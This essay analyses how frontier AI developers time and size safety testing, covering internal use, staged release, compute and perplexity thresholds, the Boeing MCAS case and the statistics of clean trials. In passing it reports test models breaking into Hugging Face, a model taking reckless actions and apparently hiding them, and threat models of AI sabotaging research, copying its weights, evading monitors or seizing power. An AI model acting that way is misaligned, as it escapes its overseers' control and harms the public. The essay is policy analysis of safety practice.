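At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies share a proxy of this kind. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each level of ability before going further, beginning with how well people can monitor the model. One measure of ability would be perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or what a company must do to pass it, and it would need both to set a limit.

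Outside assessors could make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient estimate. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff depend on close work with independent experts to deal with the risks they find. The three had just lost their jobs at OpenAI, for reasons they and the company dispute, and Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. Independent assessors may be less biased, but they still lack data that nobody has. If three assessors put a model's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 4 per cent, the average is above a 1 per cent limit and the median is below it, so the rule has to specify in advance which one counts. Putting the burden of proof on the developer suggests using the highest credible estimate, but one very pessimistic assessor could then block every frontier model.

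Parts of a limit can work without estimating the risk of catastrophe. For example, OpenAI's automatic pause depends on whether somebody acknowledged an alert in time, and an auditor with access to the records can check that.

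## The case for moving the effort to internal use and staged release

OpenAI's automatic pause operates during training, but most of the other rules take effect at public launch. Some researchers think the last weeks before launch are the wrong time to concentrate testing. By then, part of the danger has already arisen, because the company has built the model and its staff are using it. Much of the best evidence about the model doesn't exist yet, because few people outside the company have tried it.

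### Danger before launch

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argued that a powerful AI model, unlike most products, can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Testing before launch suits products such as cars and toys because the customer is the person most at risk, and a car that nobody has bought rarely hurts anyone. But thieves can steal an AI model's weights, and an employee can misuse the model. The model can also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers, and it might do so even during training. A test just before launch does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late to prevent harm from internal use.

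The stopping formula used earlier leaves this out because it assumes that no harm occurs before release. Suppose that $20 million of the $100 million expected loss from the large advance comes from theft and internal use, and that staff start using the model on the first day. The developer then tests for weeks to reduce the expected loss from public release to $2 million, while already facing an expected loss ten times as large from theft and internal use.

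METR therefore wanted developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. METR asked them to secure the weights before developing anything stronger, monitor internal use, and publish the rules they use to make these decisions. It thought tests before launch were probably necessary and did not propose dropping them, but it thought developers were neglecting the other measures much more.

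In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, which is strong evidence for METR's main claim. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and used the time to attack and harden its own research environments and extend its monitoring. It now begins safety reviews before its staff use a model.

### What only real use can show

Even a careful laboratory can't reproduce everything that millions of people will do with a model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company relies on iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger models and using the experience with each to make the next one safer. OpenAI once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single jump. A developer who expects this can only practise for the jump by treating today's models with far more caution than they seem to need, and OpenAI took this approach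 when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects continuous improvement, so it can learn from each release how people misuse a model, and society has time to adapt.

Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 sessions. A company that runs 10,000 test sessions has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If the company then admits a few customers who together run 50,000 sessions a day, the failure will appear about once every two days. If the company takes three days to notice and fix the fault, one or two more cases will occur in that time. After a full release, with 10 million sessions a day, there would be about 300.

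A staged release limits how often a fault recurs before the company reacts, but it doesn't prevent the first case. That is tolerable if the model occasionally deletes a customer's files, but staged release is no use if the first case is the model helping somebody start an epidemic.

Iterative deployment also depends on fairly small steps between models. OpenAI acknowledged that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It foresaw models whose risks would be unacceptable even given their benefits. For those, it suggested giving access only to trusted users, restricting the setting in which the model works, or releasing the AI's outputs instead of the AI itself.

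### The gap between internal and public models

If much of the danger comes from internal use and much of the evidence comes from public use, a rule that delays only public release could make things worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, makes this argument about the most extreme risk, a takeover by an AI system or by a few people who control one.

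A company first uses a model internally to help build a stronger one. The stronger model might be able to seize power once it is in public use, but its goals depend on the model that helped build it. If the earlier model was pursuing the wrong goals, or those of a small group, it could pass them on. A check just before the stronger model's launch would probably come too late. The model might appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. The company would also be under competitive pressure to launch, and might already have lost control of the weights.

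When a company delays public release but keeps using the model internally, everyone else falls further behind. A company that keeps each model to itself for ten weeks is ten weeks ahead of what the public can see. If AI later triples the speed of research, those ten weeks will contain thirty weeks of progress at the old pace, and legislators will be reacting to a much older generation of models. Outside safety researchers will be studying weaker systems, and a few companies will gain more power. Giving selected outsiders access would help a little, but the post guesses that this would miss most of the benefits of public release. It therefore tentatively warns against delaying only the public release.

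Earlier release also has downsides, most obviously misuse. According to the post, the catastrophic risk from models at the level of Claude Mythos is quite low. The post accepts that delaying the first models that do carry a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably make the following weeks or months safer. The effect over one to five years is less clear, because a delay also keeps the model from defenders and may end in a sudden jump in what everyone can do. Whether a delay helps may also depend on the field. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but models can refuse dangerous biological requests while obstructing fewer defenders.

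Faster AI research is plausibly the larger downside. Competitors can use a public model in their own research or train their models on its outputs, which speeds up the whole field and shrinks the top developer's lead. A developer that wanted to use its lead to move more carefully would have less time to do so. Safeguards that block frontier AI research might reduce the problem, and Anthropic has begun trying them.

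The post tentatively favors releasing sooner. Its case against delaying *only* the public release is persuasive for companies whose models do a large share of the research. Its case that a quick release makes society safer is weaker, because it depends on governments and outside researchers making good use of what they learn, and its main illustration is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*.

### Claude Mythos Preview

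The post's example of an unnecessary delay involves Claude Mythos Preview. During training, Anthropic saw early signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it delayed a model's widespread internal use for an alignment review, because it wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. The review took 24 hours, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

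Anthropic staff came to use Claude Mythos Preview broadly, often with more freedom and less supervision than they had given earlier models, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, points out that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Delaying the public release could not have prevented those incidents.

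On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's written scaling policy did not require this restriction. The company offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, through its Project Glasswing programme. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that access grew from a small group to several hundred infrastructure organisations.

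The partners could therefore look for flaws before most attackers had a comparable tool, while Anthropic worked on safeguards for a wider release. Anthropic had made wider access conditional on those safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The wider release came on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement and fifteen weeks after staff started using Mythos Preview. The public got Claude Fable 5 and existing Mythos users got Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) described the two in its system card as configurations of one new model. Fable 5's filters sent Claude Opus 4.8 certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities.

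Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company had set the filters conservatively and that they would divert some legitimate work. She expected them to divert less of it as testing continued after launch. This approach applies iterative deployment to the safeguards, starting with filters that block too much and relaxing them as evidence comes in.

Anthropic's timelines support METR's complaint. The new review before internal use took one day, while releasing a model of this class to the public took fifteen weeks. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the fifteen weeks also included building a new model and its safeguards, and the one-day review followed tests during training. Still, the reckless behaviour occurred during internal use, which had the shorter check.

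### Anthropic's measures in November 2026

By the autumn Anthropic was slowing the earlier stages as well. On 30 November Amodei, its chief executive, described several measures:

- Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the explanation: the company wanted better security for the weights and better alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision.
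- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, according to a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on capabilities.

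Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company may extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Pausing general release widens the gap between internal and public models. The other measures counter this by slowing the next model or restricting what staff do with the current one. Together, the measures come closer to the AI Futures Project's recommendation than the handling of Mythos Preview did in the spring.

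Forecasters expect the effect on the pace of AI to be small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland thought slightly too low. The estimate is far below six weeks because the company's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI is taking over AI research. Lifland put the median delay at about two weeks for fully automating that research and about four weeks for automating nearly all white-collar work.

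Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thought the new offer amounted to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

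A delay can do more than postpone dangerous capabilities, which is all these estimates measure. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the risk would fall even with the next model arriving on its original date. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since one company may lose a good part of its lead in a delay that barely changes when the technology arrives.

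### When nobody can recall the model

Giving defenders a head start is useful only if they act before attackers get a similar capability elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency, may steal a restricted model, train a copy on its outputs or turn to a foreign rival. Suppose that they obtain a substitute at a rate λ per year, so that their average wait is 1/λ, and that the selected defenders put protections in place at a rate μ. If the developer publishes the weights after τ years, the chance that the defenders finish before both the attackers and the publication is:

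Chance of a useful head start = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

In Commey's illustrative baseline, the defenders need about five months on average and the attackers just over a year. A one-year head start works about 70 per cent of the time. A nine-week head start, equal to the gap between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, works about a third of the time. But if the defenders need two years and the attackers three months, even an unlimited head start works only one time in nine. The length of the head start matters much less than how fast the defenders make repairs.

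Commey then compares four release policies. The model scores each policy's welfare by adding up benefits minus harms over time, counting later years less, and subtracting a one-time penalty for lasting losses that occur because nobody can recall published weights. Higher scores are better, so the best policy is the one with the least negative score.

| Policy | One-time cost of irreversibility | Welfare at baseline | Share of 2,048 settings in which it is best |
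|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only | 0 | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | 0.38, discounted to the release date | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights at once, with safeguards | 0.38 | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights at once, with minimal restrictions | 0.52 | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguards help even on open weights, because casual misusers often won't strip them out, although experts can. Controlled access does best when casual misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find a substitute. It comes out best in 18.3 per cent of the settings that Commey chose to try, and in 32.3 per cent when the range of settings is wider. These percentages are not probabilities.

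The ranking also depends heavily on the irreversibility cost, which nobody has measured. On the baseline figures, raising this cost for safeguarded open weights from 0.38 to about 0.73 would put their immediate release below controlled access. Someone who thinks published weights could contribute to a catastrophe would presumably set it much higher than that. Commey's model takes the value of catastrophic outcomes as an input, so it can show what follows from such a belief but not whether the belief is right.

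### Staged release as a spiral

Staged release resembles Boehm's game of stud poker as long as the developer can still withdraw, as a player can fold. The developer trains a model, lets its staff use it, gives some partners access and then opens it to the public. At each stage, the developer learns something that should affect the next decision. If it can't withdraw from a stage, the reviewers at the end of that stage have much less to decide.

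A model that runs on the company's own servers passes this test fairly well, but one with published weights fails it completely. When the model is on its own servers, the developer can cut off outside users or tell its staff to stop using it. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Withdrawal is therefore possible even after a public launch.

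Stopping training does not end all of its risks. METR noted that a company can end the risks from internal use by stopping that use, but a company that stops training still has weights that somebody could steal. Deleting the weights helps only if nobody has already copied them. Some effects of internal use also outlast it. If a model helped write its successor's training code, any flaw it introduced may remain in the successor after the company switches the older model off.

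Applied this way, Boehm's rule puts the most effort into the steps a developer can't undo. For the small update, a short check before staff use and a gradual public release may be enough, since the company can restore the old version. The large advance needs secure storage before training begins and thorough tests before it does any work on its successor. It also needs tests before public release for any irreversible harm that a single user could cause, because cutting off that user afterwards would not undo the harm.

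## Can a model's risk be judged before it is tested?

If risk decides how much testing a model gets, the developer has to estimate that risk before testing begins. It has to know, for example, whether a model is a small update that needs a short check or a large advance that needs a thorough one. But most of what a developer knows about a new model's risk comes from testing it.

Boehm's answer was to work in cycles. The first estimate can be crude because it determines only the first few days of testing, and the results from those days determine the next few. Under the stopping formula used earlier, the update needs 8 days of testing and the advance needs 78. A developer that doesn't know which kind of model it has can therefore start with the same tests, and it needs an estimate only on day 8, to decide whether to stop. If the early tests have correctly identified the kind of model by then,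 the developer loses nothing by not knowing at the start.

An early test can do harm if it clears a dangerous model. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be as harmless as the update or as dangerous as the advance. If the developer has to choose one test period in advance, the best choice is 65 days, with an average total expected loss of $8.5 million. A perfectly reliable 8-day test would cut that to $6.3 million. But each dangerous model the test misses is released after 8 days, with a total expected loss of $67.5 million instead of $9.8 million. If the test misses more than about one dangerous model in 13, a developer that stops after every clean result does worse than one that tests every model for 65 days. When only one model in ten is dangerous, the best common period is 37 days, and the early test can miss up to 38 per cent of dangerous models before it does worse than that common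 period. A developer can therefore use a short early test to decide how much more testing a model needs, provided that the test seldom misses a dangerous one.

### Learning from the first few trials

The best experimental evidence for working in cycles comes from customer service. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) uses 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios in which an AI agent handles an airline customer's request, such as changing a flight or cancelling a booking. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. A tester with a limited number of trials has to decide which scenarios to run and which to repeat.

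Each scenario had a fixed score for the severity of a failure: 5 if the task involved an irreversible action, 4 if it changed a booking and needed a payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 if the agent only had to look something up. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury then replayed the recorded trials 30 times under each testing rule. The uniform rule went through the scenarios in turn. A simple risk-aware rule picked a scenario at random 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise picked the one with the highest severity multiplied by its failure rate so far. The most elaborate rule also allowed for uncertainty about each failure rate, and used features of the task to predict failures in scenarios not yet tested.

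With 50 trials, the uniform rule assigned 34 per cent to scenarios that never failed in any recorded trial, compared with 5.5 per cent for the simple risk-aware rule and 2.8 per cent for the elaborate one. The table shows the failures each rule found, weighted by severity.

| Trials | Uniform | Simple risk-aware rule | Elaborate rule | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62 | 205 | 215 | 250 |
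| 100 | 124 | 382 | 375 | 470 |
| 300 | 372 | 830 | 906 | 1,006 |
| 700 | 858 | 1,056 | 1,054 | 1,057 |

With the elaborate rule, testers found 3.5 times as much as with uniform testing after 50 trials, 2.4 times after 300, and only 1.2 times after 700, when they had used most of the recorded trials. Risk matters most to the choice of tests when testers have little time, as is usual for an outside evaluator with ten days.

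Most of the gain came from early results, not advance judgement. A rule based only on how often each scenario had failed so far reached 166 with 50 trials. Multiplying by severity raised this to 205. Predicting failures from the features of a task, such as whether it involved a payment, added only about 11 points to an otherwise identical rule, and no clear advantage remained beyond 100 trials. This is encouraging for Boehm, since a tester can apparently start with very little knowledge and catch up quickly.

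The scoring makes the adaptive rules look somewhat better than they are. The published cost figures imply that about 44 of the elaborate rule's 50 trials ended in failure, against about 22 for uniform testing. But a scenario gets full credit every time it fails, so many of the 44 may be repeats of one fault. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied or more serious ones.

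Unlike these testers, a frontier developer also lacks a complete list of scenarios and a correct severity score for each. The adaptive rules can choose only among the 70 listed scenarios, and they would test a dangerous one less if its score were too low. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a scenario with few trials as "verified safe". Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are still immature, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Most organisations do not systematically list the possible misuses.

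### Computing power as a stand-in for risk

The computing power used to train a model can be measured without testing the model, so it seems to offer a way to judge risk before testing. The first company frameworks used it as a trigger for assessments. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use it to decide which models count as frontier models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations in training. Developers don't have frontier-model duties for a model below that threshold, whatever it can do.

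That threshold now misses many models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that because the rules relied on this figure alone, they did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The largest models may still exceed the threshold. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the Mythos and Fable models could have used more.

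Earlier analysts worried about the opposite error. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, called computing power a useful proxy for ability and expected that regulators would have to raise their thresholds over time or deal with a large number of models. Better training methods, however, are a reason to lower thresholds. If methods became five times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need fewer than 10^25 within 18 months, and a fixed threshold would miss it.

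Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the line to 10^25, which the EU's AI Act already uses. McCandlish expects this to affect his own company more than most, because he believes it trains more efficiently. A lower line also catches more harmless models. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Testing each one for four weeks would waste a lot of time, but a two-day screen would not. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended roughly this approach, using computing power as a first filter to trigger notification and evaluation, then using the evaluation to decide what safeguards a model needs. Setting a low line and following it with a quick test is probably the best way to use computing power.

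### Other early signs

Developers can also measure pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, which OpenAI has proposed using for shared limits. This measure is available before reinforcement learning begins, and Kaplan considers it a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An evaluator from METR, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it was a much better guide than computing power alone because it also reflects gains in efficiency.

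Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which would suggest a stronger model, but it scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

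Kaplan also objected that a company could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model. He added that if regulators restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater danger of models learning goals that nobody intended. He would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Those are sensible additions, but a developer has to test the trained model to measure any of them, so they can't be used to judge its risk before testing.

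Past models can supply a forecast as long as progress is steady, but in 2026 it sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February. Over the following nine months, the old trend would give a fall of less than 0.02, while the new trend gives about 0.12. Estimates of existing models are also becoming less certain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

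A missed jump in capability could do the most damage in biology. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal such a jump in advance.

Arithmetic makes his doubt plausible. If a harmful project has ten stages and a model gets each right 70 per cent of the time, it completes all ten about 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per stage, that rises to 35 per cent, and at 95 per cent, to 60 per cent. A tester who measures only complete successes will see almost none until shortly before the model becomes dangerous. Testing the stages separately would give earlier warning, but only for projects whose stages the testers already know. In December, after American security agencies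 issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that AI would gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance".

Early estimates are still useful. A model that scores far above its predecessor on a cheap test almost certainly deserves more testing. Inferring low risk from a low score is less reliable, but a risk-driven rule depends on that inference whenever it exempts a model from further tests.

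### How Boeing classified MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of this error. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when a sensor registered too steep an angle.

Boeing then had to classify the danger of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. It chose "major", two steps below "catastrophic" on aviation's scale of severity. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, explains the reasoning. Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. These assumptions were consistent with official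 guidance.

Boeing also tested pilots' response to the failure in a simulator, but its engineers produced the failure by moving the tail directly. They did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have shaken the control column to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude alerts. In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. It repeated the pilot evaluation and kept the classification.

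The classification determined which analyses Boeing had to do next. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, investigated the first of the two crashes that followed. It found in its final report that, because of the "major" rating, Boeing did not have to do two analyses that the rules required only for hazardous or catastrophic failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers take each part in turn and work out what happens if it fails. In a fault tree analysis, they start from the accident and trace the combinations of failures that could cause it. KNKT concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis could have identified MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as a weakness. Boeing could have used two sensors, but the rating did not require it to.

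On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, until the crew could no longer counter it, and all 189 people on board died. Another 157 died on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March after a similar sensor fault. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on both flights, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, differed from what Boeing had assumed. The crew of that previous flight had survived by switching off the electric control of the tail.

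The same thing can happen with any system of risk tiers. If a developer rates a model's risk too high, the extra tests will take some days but will probably reveal the mistake. A rating that is too low is harder to catch, because the developer skips the tests that would have revealed it. The low tier will then appear to have an excellent record because nobody has looked closely at the models in it.

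Boeing rated the failure after assuming that pilots would correct it, and an AI developer could make a similar mistake. It might put a model in a low tier because it expects its monitors to catch any misbehaviour, and then skip the tests that would show whether the monitors work. It would be safer to assign the tier on the assumption that the safeguards fail.

### Catching the models rated too low

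One remedy is to require some testing at every tier, as the 28-day minimum does, but the Boeing case shows why a minimum should not be set only in days. Another month in the simulator would have revealed little if the engineers had kept moving the tail directly. A better minimum would also require certain kinds of test for every model, such as one complete attempt at each severe harm, with the safeguards off and with the tools that users will be able to connect.

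Another option is to have outsiders classify the risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification of Boeing's aircraft to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. When it reviewed the redesigned MCAS, it delegated none of the findings on whether the design complied with the rules (FAA, 2022). An international panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities had also recommended a safety team inside the manufacturer, independent of the designers and with authority to influence the design.

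An independent classifier would have no commercial motive for a low rating, but might still make the same error. The assumptions about pilots were industry standards that the FAA also used, so an FAA engineer might well have chosen "major" too. An outside classifier also needs to know what it is classifying. According to KNKT, Boeing did not submit the required documentation of the updated analysis, and the FAA's own flight control specialists may have been unaware of the design change. For AI, an outside body would need the developer's early results and its reasons for the proposed tier. It would do more good by challenging those reasons than by reapplying the developer's checklist.

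The international panel still wanted the amount of assessment to depend on the effect of a change. It objected to judging that effect piece by piece, because any change might interact with the rest of the aircraft, the crew and their training. For a frontier model, this would mean reconsidering the tier whenever the developer gives the model new tools or lets it work longer without supervision, even if the weights stay the same.

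A less familiar remedy is to choose some low-rated models at random and test them as thoroughly as the most dangerous ones. Because the choice ignores the developer's risk estimate, it can expose errors in that estimate. The simple risk-aware rule in the airline experiment did something similar by making 10 per cent of its picks at random, and it still found more than three times as much as uniform testing with 50 trials.

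Random deep testing is an expensive way to catch individual dangerous models. Giving a harmless update 78 days of testing instead of 8 adds about $5.1 million to its total expected loss, while giving the full 78 days to a dangerous model misrated as low-risk saves about $57.7 million. The deep test therefore pays for itself by catching dangerous models alone only if more than about 8 per cent of low-rated models are that dangerous. For the 28-day floor, the threshold is about 1.8 per cent. A developer could avoid most of the delay by releasing the update on schedule and running the deep test at the same time, but only if withdrawing the model could still undo the harm.

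The larger benefit of random deep tests is learning how often the early tests are wrong. If the early tests misrate one low-tier model in ten, 30 random deep tests have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, assuming the deep tests themselves are reliable. A company that deep-tests only four updates a year has a 34 per cent chance of finding one in that year, so companies would learn much faster by pooling their results or letting a regulator choose models at random from all of them. Showing that the early tests are rarely wrong would take longer, because ruling out an error rate as low as 1 per cent with similar confidence requires about 300 deep tests that find no mistakes, and even the whole industry could not run that many quickly. When a deep test does find a misrated model, the developer should re-examine every other model that passed the same early tests, including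 those already in use.

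## How much does more testing time reduce risk?

Boehm's curve is based on the assumption that testing steadily lowers risk. In the base example, each day of testing removes about 5 per cent of the remaining expected loss, so a developer can always reduce risk further by testing longer. Supporters of a minimum test period rely on much the same assumption, and a risk limit is useful only if a practical amount of testing can show that a model is below it. Those who would shift the effort to internal use and staged release doubt that tests before launch can reveal much of the danger, however long they last.

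Testing lowers risk only when somebody acts on the results, usually by fixing a fault. A clean result leaves the risk unchanged but makes people more confident that it was already low, and that confidence builds slowly.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

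(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

This is where the figure of 300 deep tests for an error rate of 1 per cent came from. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes 3 million. If a single trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million to rule out the one-in-a-million rate. Fixing the fault creates a new version of the model, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

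Proof of a low failure rate therefore accumulates more slowly than expected loss falls in the stopping formula. In the formula, expected loss halves every 14 days, so by day 84 it is 1/32 of what it was on day 14. To halve the failure rate that clean trials can rule out, a tester has to double the total number of trials. At a constant number of trials per day, that rate would not fall to 1/32 of its day-14 level until day 448.

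In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a single failure. If they ran ten thousand copies at once, it would take 114 years.

Engineers had hoped to save time by repairing each bug and extrapolating from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as testers removed bugs. Each repair cut that chance to roughly a quarter of its previous level, so the next bug took roughly four times as long to appear. On that trend, the program would be reliable enough for the aircraft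 after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

A slowdown like this matters most for dangerous products. Suppose testing still removes 5 per cent of the expected loss a day at first, but then becomes less productive, so that the expected loss after t days is A/(1 + kt). The best test period for the large advance rises from 78 days to 121, and the remaining expected loss rises from $2 million to about $14 million.

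Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real life. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 16 days. They thought this would rarely help with real-time systems such as flight controls. Faster testing suits chatbots better, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. At 100,000 simulated conversations a day, 3 million would take a month, or three days with ten times the computing power.

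Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a similar argument in 1993. They examined long tests, extrapolation from repairs, backup systems and good engineering practice, and concluded that even combined, these often fell short of the required proof by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that their basic conclusion still held, although cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They now worried less about the number of trials and more about whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that marked the answers could be trusted. AI developers have both problems, and they often use another AI model to mark the answers.

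Some engineers took the 1993 argument as a reason to reject failure probabilities for software altogether, as a waste of effort and a temptation to self-deception. Others thought it vindicated DO-178B (the predecessor of DO-178C), a standard for certifying software without such figures. Littlewood and Strigini replied that choosing between sets of engineering practices still requires some idea of how often the resulting systems fail. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

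IEC 61508, the industrial standard with four safety levels, highly recommends statistical testing at the top level. But it also states that demonstrating extreme reliability this way is very difficult, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. By the 3/p rule, showing that a system meets the top level's limit of one dangerous failure per 100 million hours would take 300 million hours of running without a dangerous failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

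### Failures nobody has seen yet

Frontier developers can seldom estimate risk from a test record with no failures. Their testers find failures and someone fixes them, so the developers need to know how likely the next user is to encounter a failure nobody has seen.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for when to stop testing. In each testing session, an imaginary gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold, say 10 per cent. At full stakes, the gambler's money grows by 10 per cent after a session without a new kind of failure and shrinks by 90 per cent after a session with one. If the true chance is above the threshold, the gambler loses money on average. A gambler whose money has grown twentyfold is therefore either right or very lucky, and the developer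 can stop testing with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below the threshold.

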